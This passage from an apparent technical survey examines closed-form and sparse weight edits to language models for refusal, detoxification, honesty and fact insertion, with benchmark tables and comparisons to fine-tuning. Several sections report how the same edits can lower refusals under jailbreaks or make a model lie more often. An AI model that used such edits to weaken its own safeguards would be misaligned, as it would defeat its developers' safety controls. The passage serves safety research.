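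Sun and colleagues prove three theorems about the form of the update. The first shows that a rank-one edit leaves all orthogonal outputs unchanged only if it writes along v. The second shows that k makes the change correlate as strongly as possible with what the component already writes along v. The third shows that the formula for λ is the unique optimum of an objective that rewards alignment with v and penalises large or numerous edits. Their results on refusals are purely experimental.

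The edit raised Llama 2 7B Chat's average refusal rate for harmful requests under two kinds of jailbreak from 49.9% to 88.2%. Average accuracy on maths, coding and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, a larger drop than in ROSI's tests. The edited model also refused about 66% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 60.1% before the edit. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, reached only 60.5% refusals under jailbreaks, with a similar rate of mistaken refusals.

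The same study adapted AlphaEdit to safety by editing the MLP of a single layer to return values taken from refusals for keys from harmful prompts, while preserving its outputs for keys from harmless ones. The refusal rate rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for changing behaviour. However, they applied their own method to the whole model rather than one layer, so the number of layers could also explain the difference in results.

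### Changing selected weights

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to fix this without training. They select MLP neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, then change only the weights that feed into those neurons. They aim to make a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example, activate these neurons as its English version does.

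Let the rows of X_h be the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in other languages, and the rows of X_s its inputs for harmless prompts. Let D be the gap between the English activations and the current ones. The edit minimises

‖X_hΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_sΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

over all updates of rank at most r, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Without the limit on rank, the solution is ΔW = Q⁻¹X_hᵀD, with Q = X_hᵀX_h + γX_sᵀX_s + λI. Apart from the size penalty, this is MEMIT's formula with inputs written as rows. Liang and colleagues prove how to find the best low-rank update. They factor Q as RᵀR, multiply the unrestricted solution by R, keep the r largest singular values of the result and multiply by R⁻¹.

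The theorem gives the exact optimum of this objective, but the objective only approximates what the neurons do because it omits their nonlinear activation function. The second term, which Liang and colleagues call a null-space constraint, is only a penalty, so the edit has no preservation guarantee like AlphaEdit's.

A rule from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, picks out individual weights to rescale. It compares prompts that tell the model to answer falsely with matched prompts that ask for the truth. For each number j in a layer's input, let F_j and T_j be its average activity on the two sets. Up to a constant factor, the score of the weight W_ij is

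|W_ij| (rF_j − T_j).

With r = 0.37, the score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under instructions to lie. The edit multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by the same number, which shrinks them, sets them to zero or reverses their signs.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that if every edited weight has a positive score, T_j is less than rF_j for every affected input. The upper limit on how far the layer's output can move is therefore at most r times as large for truthful prompts as for lying ones. The actual changes may not follow this ratio. If the limits were 10 for lying prompts and 3.7 for truthful ones, the output could still move by 1 for lying prompts and 3 for truthful ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues say that the bounds motivate the scoring rule and that they evaluate its effect on behaviour empirically.

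In tests on five models ordered to lie, the edit raised the average share of honest answers on the LIARS' BENCH benchmark from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 77.4% for a system prompt asking for honesty. A second edit, built from requests for sexist answers, cut such answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. A prompt asking for fairness cut them to 30.2%, and the edit and prompt together cut them to 11.9%.

The honesty edit also made four models less likely to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction, by 8 to 29 percentage points. In multi-turn conversations, it made two of four models slightly less honest. It had no effect on lying when the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. The edit thus seems to weaken obedience to instructions to write false statements, rather than make models more honest in general.

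### The same formulas can make safety worse

The proofs hold even for edits that have the opposite of the intended effect. When Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, but when they applied it to layers 1 to 10, the score rose to 74.6%. In both cases, the edit completely removed the chosen directions from the output of every edited matrix. Skipping the step that removes μ lowered toxicity to 9.9%, but only because the model wrote nonsense.

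Sun and colleagues' third theorem allows α to be zero. The formula then changes every component with a nonzero g, and the result is still the exact optimum of their objective. But on Llama 2 7B Chat, refusals under jailbreaks fell to 0.05%, and average accuracy on the general tests fell to 6.3%.

Choosing the wrong examples can do similar damage. Liang and colleagues normally calculate their edit from two sets of anchor prompts. When they left out one set, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.2 1B rose from 28.3% before any edit to 68.6%, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from 18.6% to 0.1%. The theorem applies to this edit too, because it takes the examples as given.

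ROSI has the same weakness. *Turning the Spell Around* applies it to the Dolphin models, whose developers trained them not to refuse. For a Dolphin model based on Qwen2.5 3B, the researchers computed the direction s while a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. After they removed the system prompt, the edit raised refusals from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they computed s without the system prompt, the edit lowered refusals to 33.6%. The vectors for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped much more in that case, so the difference between their averages was a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

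The bound from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues depends on the size of the change to the selected weights but not on its sign. Enlarging those weights instead of shrinking them made Llama 3.1 8B lie about 12 percentage points more often.

Researchers avoid such failures by testing. Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of directions by cross-validation. Sun and colleagues tried a grid of settings, discarded those that produced broken text and ranked the rest by their effect on held-out prompts. Developers choose training settings in much the same way. A closed-form edit can therefore still overfit to the tests used to select it, even though the final calculation has no gradient steps.

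### Direct comparisons with training

ProFS has the most detailed comparison with a training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Uppaal and colleagues analyse its first gradient step in a simplified model with a single weight matrix W, in which the probability of a token y after a vector x is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx). Here w_y is a fixed vector for that token. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is the average over all pairs of

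w₊(x⁺)ᵀ − w₋(x⁻)ᵀ

where w₊ and w₋ belong to the tokens that follow the toxic and the ordinary sentence. Under the statistical model, this average contains the toxic directions B, but also μ, noise and context. The context doesn't cancel, because the two sentences continue with different tokens. DPO needs many pairs to average out the unwanted terms, whereas the SVD extracts the main directions at once. Uppaal and colleagues therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step.

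ProFS and DPO are not equivalent. In the simplified DPO gradient, the toxic directions are on the input side of W, whereas ProFS removes them from the output side. Real training also takes many steps, and the network is nonlinear. Some experimental evidence supports a link between the two. In GPT-2, the first DPO gradient overlapped with the ProFS directions much more than a random matrix did, and the overlap grew with the number of preference pairs.

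The table shows toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium, which a classifier assigned to the model's continuations of prompts known to provoke toxic text.

| Training or editing data | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 5 pairs | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 pairs | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 pairs | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 pairs | 37.6% | 26.6% |
| 500 pairs, half of them mislabelled | 51.4% | 28.2% |

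ProFS did better than DPO at every size, and its advantage was largest with 50 to 100 pairs. The last row fits the algebra, in which a mislabelled pair pushes DPO in the wrong direction but has almost no effect on the SVD. The ProFS edit took 16 seconds, and DPO training took 187 seconds.

The edit harmed the model's general ability to predict text more than DPO did. With 500 pairs, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 after the edit and to 29.8 after DPO. The training runs used default settings, and DPO did no better with 1,000 pairs than with 500, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. These results are also from GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. On the larger Mistral 7B, with 500 examples of more general preferences, another language model preferred the edited model's replies to the original's in 78.2% of cases, and the DPO-trained model's replies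 to the original's in 74.1%.

Training did better in most of the multilingual tests. Liang and colleagues compared their edit with MPO, which trains a model to favour safe replies in other languages as strongly as it does in English. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, averaged over English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Bengali and Hebrew.

| Model | Unedited | Edit | MPO (training) | Both |
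|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.5% | 19.8% | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 61.6% | 47.3% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 22.7% | 12.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0% | 15.1% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The edit was slightly better than training on both Llama models, but it made both less safe in Hebrew. It was worse than training on all five Qwen models, sometimes by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5 7B, training raised accuracy on multilingual maths problems from 32.0% to 38.4%, while the edit left it nearly unchanged at 31.6%. Using both methods gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers on six of the seven models, so the edit often corrected unsafe behaviour that remained after training.

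Sun and colleagues compared their edit with full fine-tuning and with a rank-one LoRA. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models also began to refuse harmless requests and lost much of their accuracy, especially Mistral 7B. The LoRA had almost no effect. This comparison favours the edit, because the edit used both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained only on the refusals and so had no examples of when to answer. A fairer test would use the same two sets of examples for both methods, or add a constraint during training that protects the model's answers to harmless prompts.

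The other two methods have not been compared directly with safety training. *Turning the Spell Around* describes ROSI as about as robust as approaches based on fine-tuning while needing far fewer resources, but its main refusal and jailbreak tests compare edited models only with unedited ones. An appendix also reports refusal rates for LoRA and Safe LoRA, alone and combined with ROSI. Those models were trained on ordinary instructions, so the experiment measured how well refusals survive fine-tuning, not how well training can strengthen them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do not compare their honesty edit with fine-tuning because fine-tuning needs labelled replies and gradients, which they regard as a different class of resources. Their edit beats a system prompt and activation steering on average, but the results don't show whether a developer who is able to train the model should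 use it.

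## Does an edit hold for paraphrases and for what follows from it?

People can word the question "Where is the Space Needle?" in many ways, and a useful edit has to change the answer to every version. ROME and AlphaEdit compute their update from one key per fact. A paraphrase usually produces a different key, so the edit may only partly apply to it.

### How much of the edit reaches a paraphrase

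In the two-dimensional example, the null-space update adds R = (−0.6, 0.2) to the output for the edited key (0.6, 0.8) and does not change the output for the protected key (1, 0). If a paraphrase has the key (0.8, 0.6), its output changes by (−0.45, 0.15), three quarters of R. If a paraphrase's key lies along the protected direction, its output does not change.

Because the update writes only along R, every key receives some multiple of R. For a key k, ROME's multiple is

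k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

and for a null-space edit without a size penalty it is

k\*ᵀPk / (k\*ᵀPk\*).

The multiple is 1 for the edited key, but for other keys it can exceed 1 or be negative. In the example, the edit adds 125% of R to the output for the key (0, 1) and subtracts 75% of R from the output for (0.8, −0.6), which moves that output in the wrong direction.

A paraphrase may also need a different change. In the example, W is the identity, so the output for (0.8, 0.6) would have to change by (−0.8, 0.4) to reach the wanted value (0, 1), and no multiple of R equals that change. But the paraphrase may not need to reach (0, 1), since later layers can turn many different vectors into the same answer.

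Protecting other keys can weaken an edit's effect on paraphrases. The smallest update, which ignores the protected key, changes the paraphrase's output by 96% of R, compared with 78% for ROME and 75% for the null-space edit. Protection reduces the change here because the paraphrase's key is closer to the protected direction than the edited key is. The formulas also don't distinguish paraphrases from unrelated questions. If a question about another building had the same key as the paraphrase, (0.8, 0.6), its output would change by the same share of R.

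Park, Kim and Jo (2025) found this trade-off in real models. Their method, SUIT, first removes from each edited key the part that many subjects share, then applies AlphaEdit's formula. Removing more of the shared part improved specificity, but beyond a certain point it weakened the edit on both the original prompts and their paraphrases. After 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, SUIT succeeded on fewer paraphrases than AlphaEdit (58.2% versus 69.4%) but had higher specificity (19.5% versus 12.8%).

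Some questions about the same subject produce identical keys. Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's key depends only on the text up to that token. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore produce the same key at the last token of the name, which is where these methods edit. An edit that adds R there for the first question also adds it for the second, whose answer stays the same only if later layers don't use it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists edits that share a subject but concern different relations as an open problem.

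### Paraphrase scores and free generation

Edited models score high on paraphrases in standard benchmarks. Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a collection of false facts, into three models. The models gave the new answer to 97–98% of the edited prompts and 89–95% of the paraphrases. However, they kept their old answers to only 31–49% of questions about neighbouring facts.

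Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether such scores hold up in realistic use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and edited models to correct their wrong answers, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each edit. The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit. In the realistic test, the model gets task instructions and writes until it stops, and another language model judges the answer.

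The table shows success on paraphrased questions, first in the usual test and then in the realistic one. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

| Model | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.6% → 56.0% | 74.4% → 41.1% | 79.1% → 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.2% → 50.3% | 73.5% → 43.5% | 78.8% → 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.8% → 57.6% | 86.5% → 57.0% | 88.6% → 56.6% |

Most of this drop has little to do with paraphrasing. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored only 69.1% in the realistic test even on the questions used for the edit. The paper's headline average of 38.5% on such questions for Llama 2 includes two methods that store edits in added modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four methods average 52%.

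Yang and colleagues also changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 of the original questions. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 98.5% in the usual test. Adding instructions lowered this to 93.0%, free generation to 85.1%, and judging the answer as a whole to 78.3%. The largest drop, to 55.6%, came from letting the model decide when to stop, because edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. A test of a safety edit that checks only the first few words would likewise count a refusal followed by lock-picking instructions as a success.

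Teacher forcing hides errors because it supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that in free generation, one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer. Teacher forcing can therefore inflate scores on tests that give partial credit. A stricter test requires every token of the answer to be the model's first choice after the correct earlier tokens. A model that passes will write the whole answer unaided if it always picks its first choice. Park and colleagues used this criterion for CounterFact, so teacher forcing did not inflate their scores, but their test ignores anything the model writes after the answer.

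Longer answers cause further problems. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models edited with a whole passage have difficulty recalling its facts without the surrounding text, especially facts from late in the passage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds a similar weakness in models that generate text by filling in blanks. Edits worked for one-token answers but became less reliable as answers grew longer, because the search for the target value did not cover the partly filled answers that occur during generation.

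### Other languages

A translation is a paraphrase whose key is very different from the original's. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* describes tests of facts edited into Llama 3.1 8B in English. With AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. ROME and MEMIT did poorly in this experiment even in English.

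Under ROME, the translated key received an average of 0.21 times R for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. With MEMIT, which made 50 edits at once, each translated key received a mixture of all 50. The combined weight of the 49 unrelated edits was 4 to 5 times that of the relevant edit for German and 8 to 20 times for Hindi and Urdu. Equal weights would give a ratio of 7, so a typical unrelated edit affected a Hindi or Urdu prompt more than the relevant edit did.

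To test whether the keys were the main obstacle, the researchers trained the model to represent the same fact similarly in all five languages. The multiples rose to between 0.52 and 0.86, but ROME's success rate improved much less consistently. It rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and from 33.6% to 39.5% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. The training also lowered scores on a test of language understanding by 4 to 8 points.

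They attribute the remaining failures to the direction of R. An edit made directly in Hindi would change the layer's output in a largely different direction from the English edit. But English rewordings showed much of the same mismatch. In a sample of 21 facts, the part of the needed change perpendicular to R was 0.72 times as long as R for an English paraphrase, 0.83 for an inverted sentence ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y") and 0.94 for Hindi. The total mismatch also correlated only weakly with the loss of success (0.11 to 0.22). An auditor could therefore calculate exactly how much of an edit reaches a translated prompt without knowing whether the answer will change.

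### What should change along with the edited fact

When one fact changes, others often should too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. Park and colleagues ran it on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, each made separately. The table illustrates the six tests with questions for the edit "Tom's sister is Ann", where Tom runs a company called Acme.

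| Test | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Ann's brother? | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Compositionality I | Where was Tom's sister born? | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sister of Acme's boss? | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Tommy's sister? | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Preservation | Who are Tom's other siblings? | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Relation specificity | Where does Tom live? | 0.60 | 0.22 |

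AlphaEdit handled other names for the subject perfectly but usually failed on logical consequences. The formula helps to explain these failures, because the edit was fitted to Tom's key and a question about Ann's brother produces Ann's key. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 may come from only a few questions, so small differences between methods mean little. In the original 2023 comparison, the best method put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

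Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured how edits to GPT-J affect related facts. After edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer for 66.8% of the related facts that should have changed. But it lost 71.2% of the nearby facts that it had known and should have kept, such as a person's nationality after an edit to their sports team. AlphaEdit's preservation theorem doesn't prevent this, because a question about the nationality can produce the same key that the edit changes.

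### When the edited fact is one step in a chain

MQuAKE is a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, at least one of them edited. For example, after an edit that makes the baseball player Eddie Mathews a British citizen, the model should give London as the capital of his country. MQuAKE-CF uses invented changes to facts, and MQuAKE-T uses real ones. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had to answer without writing out the intermediate steps.

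| Method | CF: single facts | CF: chains | T: single facts | T: chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 66.0% | 27.6% | 92.3% | 66.0% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 89.5% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 91.5% | 81.4% |

Yao and colleagues traced how models answer such questions. For the prompt "The capital of the country of citizenship of Fyodor Dostoyevsky is", early layers work out "Russia" at the end of Dostoyevsky's name. Middle layers copy it to the last token of the prompt, where later layers look up the capital. To test this account, they replaced the intermediate entity at the last token with another, such as France with China in a question about currency. The answer changed to match the new entity in 85% of cases on Llama 3 8B and 97% on Qwen2.5 7B.

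Suppose an edit has changed the capital of Russia, and a prompt asks for the capital of Dostoyevsky's country without naming Russia. The edited fact is then the second step in the chain. When Llama 3 8B answered such chains correctly, the intermediate entity became detectable at the last token at layer 13 on average. Park and colleagues, following earlier work, applied AlphaEdit to layers 4 to 8 of this model. By the time "Russia" reaches the last token, where the model looks up the capital, the computation has already passed the edited layers. The entity is detectable earlier, around layer 6, at the end of Dostoyevsky's name, but an inferred country need not produce the same key as a written one. The edit still returns exactly the right value for its key, but the question may never produce that key. This fits AlphaEdit's score of zero on Compositionality II, which tests this case.

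Editing later layers can instead fail when the edited fact is the first step, because the new country may appear too late for the model to look up its capital. Even after an early edit, the signal for the new country may be too weak or may not reach the last token. A model that writes "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia" before answering might avoid the second-step failure, because the country's name is then in the text.

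CaKE, Yao and colleagues' method, trains the model on tasks that require reasoning with the new fact. One task temporarily gives a country a colour and then asks for the capital of "the country colored in green". CaKE did much better than the closed-form edits on questions that chain facts together, but its gains come from training examples, without a provable guarantee.

### Which consequences should follow?

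Some apparent failures to update related facts may not be errors, because the edit doesn't determine which of those facts should change. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris could imply either that the tower is now in France or that Paris is now in the United States.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the beliefs that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor. The anchor and the edit together determine which other beliefs should change. Liu and colleagues prove that two common choices of anchor fail for false facts that contradict some of a model's beliefs but not all of them:

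- With an empty anchor, the model drops only beliefs that contradict the edit by themselves. It keeps "the Space Needle is in the United States" and "Paris is in France", which together still contradict the edit.
- With an anchor of every belief that doesn't contradict the edit by itself, both of those beliefs stay fixed. Adding the edit then implies that the tower both is and isn't in France.

A language model can't be confident in two incompatible answers, so Liu and colleagues predicted that a contradiction would make it less certain of both. In their tests, models became less sure which country A was in when the prompt contained a false statement such as "A is located near to B", where A and B are in different countries. Describing an event that would make the statement true reduced this uncertainty. These tests changed only the prompt, so they don't show how a weight edit would behave.

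Choosing AlphaEdit's protected keys also means choosing what an edit should leave unchanged, because the formula preserves the layer's outputs for those keys whether or not the edit should change the facts they come from. Safety edits require the same kind of choice. A developer who makes a model refuse to explain lock-picking must also decide whether it should still explain how locks work.

### Fine-tuning on the same tests

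Fine-tuning does at least as well as closed-form editing on many of these tests. In the realistic test on QAEdit, FT-M beat ROME and MEMIT on paraphrases, clearly on Llama 2 and narrowly on the other two models. The order was reversed on zsRE, an older question set, where ROME answered 78.9% of paraphrases correctly on Llama 3 8B and FT-M 69.8%. LoRA beat all three closed-form methods on questions that require chaining facts, though it was no better than AlphaEdit on the single facts in MQuAKE-CF.

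Earlier comparisons may have underestimated fine-tuning. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, observe that editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next. On 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, cycling through all the facts repeatedly, as ordinary training does, raised FT-M's paraphrase success from 52.6% to 75.1%.

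Fine-tuning involves the same trade-off as closed-form edits. Yang and colleagues found that training early layers helped most with paraphrases, whereas training later layers better preserved general abilities. Averaging gradients over more examples also protected those abilities but made edits less reliable on paraphrases. Their final method, LocFT-BF, favours preservation. *KLOD* (2026) tested LocFT-BF with free generation after 3,000 edits and found that it succeeded on 53.0% of paraphrases.

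### Editing several phrasings or facts together

Yang and colleagues suggest training on several phrasings of each fact, since current methods usually use only one. A closed-form edit can likewise include several keys. In the two-dimensional example, an update that ignores the protected key can add exactly R for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), but the protected key's output then moves by 0.45, compared with 0.38 when only the first key is edited. With exact protection, no update can add exactly R for both, because after the projection the two keys have the same direction but different lengths. The best compromise gives the first key 112% of R and the second 84%. Real layers have many more dimensions and so more room to fit several keys, but the guarantee still covers only the keys on the list. A proof for a whole region of inputs would cover an unlisted paraphrase only if the region were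 wide enough to include a changed word, which a later section examines.

Huang and colleagues propose choosing the target values for related facts together. Their method, JNO, lists neighbouring facts that should change and others that should stay the same, then searches for target values under two penalties. One penalty discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values must be 1 apart, the edited matrix has to stretch the difference tenfold, so its spectral norm is at least 10.

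The other penalty discourages large changes to facts whose keys resemble protected ones because, as with AlphaEdit, exact protection means those changes need a larger update.

If the search can't find values that produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit. Otherwise it applies AlphaEdit's formula to the chosen values. Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7% on the RippleEdits measures of propagation and preservation. The method needs a list of which neighbouring facts should change, which it generates with logical rules and prompts to a language model, so an error in the list becomes part of the edit.

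## What happens when many edits are combined?

If two updates both map a key to zero, so does their sum, because (Δ₁ + Δ₂)k = Δ₁k + Δ₂k = 0. The same is true of any number of updates, whether a formula or projected training produced them. AlphaEdit's constraint should therefore protect the sampled Wikipedia keys as well after ten thousand edits as after one. In practice, models often break down after several thousand AlphaEdit edits. The constraint holds only approximately, and it doesn't cover the facts that earlier edits inserted.

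### How leakage adds up

AlphaEdit's approximate null space includes every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold τ, so one edit can leak up to √τ times the size of its update. Fang and colleagues give τ as 0.01, but their released code uses 0.02, according to *FedAlphaEdit*. At 0.02, the limit is 0.14 times the update's size.

For T edits, the leakage is at most √τ‖Δ₁ + … + Δ_T‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This bound is larger when the updates point in similar directions. With τ = 0.02, the bound for 2,000 updates of size 1 is 283 if they are all identical and 6.3 if they are all orthogonal to one another.

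These figures limit the total leakage only if K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over keys. *FedAlphaEdit* describes the Wikipedia matrix in the released code as an average over samples. If the projector comes from that average, the figures limit only the root-mean-square change per key, and a few rare keys can change by far more than that.

A threshold of 0.02 is loose for an averaged matrix. *FisherEdit* found that in one layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceed it, so the projector is almost the identity matrix. Removing the projector while keeping AlphaEdit's penalty on update size made little difference to efficacy, generality or specificity over most of the range tested. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three. This fits the bound, since for a fixed threshold the leakage depends on the size of the total update. A stricter threshold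 improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy, because the extra directions it removed also carried information the edits needed.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured leakage during 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. Under AlphaEdit, leakage grew steadily and was often higher than under MEMIT. The methods' objectives may explain why. MEMIT penalises leakage directly, with a weight of 15,000. Along a direction with an average eigenvalue of 0.019, just below the threshold, this weight gives a penalty of 285 on the squared change. AlphaEdit drops the leakage penalty after projecting, which leaves only a size penalty with a weight of 10.

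The BetaEdit method restores the leakage penalty inside the approximate null space. On Llama 3, a penalty weight of 0 or 10 led to collapse within 5,000 edits. A weight of 10,000 kept specificity high but made the edits less successful.

### How edits disturb one another

AlphaEdit penalises changes to earlier edits but does not prevent them. The penalty adds kkᵀ for each earlier key k to the matrix that its update formula inverts. MEMIT can use the same term.

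Suppose two successive edits are each meant to add 1 to the same output number, the first for the key (1, 0) and the second for (0.6, 0.8). Let the penalty on other changes be 0.1 times the squared size of the update. The first update is (0.91, 0). If the second is computed without regard to the first, it is (0.55, 0.73), which moves the first key's output by another 0.55. If the extra term penalizes changes to that output, the second update becomes (0.07, 1.04) and moves it by only 0.07. This second update is slightly larger, but the size of the combined update falls from 1.63 to 1.43 because the two updates point in less similar directions.

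Liu and colleagues present a theorem that this term always reduces the size of the total update, which would explain why protecting earlier edits also helps to preserve general abilities. They assume that the edits don't conflict, meaning that the inner product of any two updates (the sum of the products of their matching entries) isn't negative. As stated, this assumption isn't enough. If the two edits in the example write to different output numbers, their inner product is zero, which the assumption allows, but the term increases the total size from 1.29 to 1.38.

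Their measurements support the conclusion for real edits. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the total stayed smaller with the term than without it. Doubling MEMIT's ordinary penalty, or protecting random keys instead of the edited ones, also reduced the total somewhat but made the edits less successful.

The benefit depends on the edits having distinct keys, which the standard datasets ensure by giving each edit a different subject. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 at the prompt's last token (often a common word such as "is"), efficacy was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. Editing at the subject's last token instead gave 96.8% after 300 edits. Safety edits could have the same problem, because chat prompts on different topics end with the same formatting tokens.

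*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty on earlier edits with a constraint. After an edit with the key k, the method computes Pk, the part of k that the projector P still allows. It scales Pk to a unit vector q and replaces P with P − qqᵀ. Later updates then don't change the edited weight matrix's output for k.

For example, suppose a layer has three input dimensions and the editor protects the key (1, 0, 0). An edit with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses up the second dimension, so later edits can act only on the third. An edit with the key (0, 0.6, 0.8) is still possible, but it leaves no dimension for further edits. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if the method discards no small components, every later update maps all the original and edited keys to zero. A layer of Llama 3 8B can therefore take at most 14,336 edits with independent keys, even if the editor protects no original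 keys.

The software discards small components, and Lyu and colleagues bound the resulting distance from the ideal projector. We can infer little from this bound about the original knowledge in a real model. When the original keys have full rank, the ideal projector is zero, and any projector that still permits an edit is at distance 1 from it, the largest possible.

EvoEdit nevertheless preserves earlier edits much better than AlphaEdit in tests. After Lyu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

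### Thousands of edits in practice

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000, in batches of 100. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
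| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A score near 49% is no better than chance, so it means these models had lost both the old facts and the new ones, not that half the edits worked.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but they can't explain why two models recovered after 5,000 more, when a full null space would still be full. Another result for GPT-J also counts against a general limit. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 5,000 edits to it, one at a time, and 95.9% of the new answers were the model's top prediction. The low score for GPT-J may therefore come from something specific to the reproduction. The partial recovery of Llama 3 8B has some independent support, since Lyu and colleagues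 report a similar score of 66.8% after 10,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues used a harder setting. They made edits one at a time and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's first choice, so a broken model scores about zero instead of 50%. All three methods in the table protected earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
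| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

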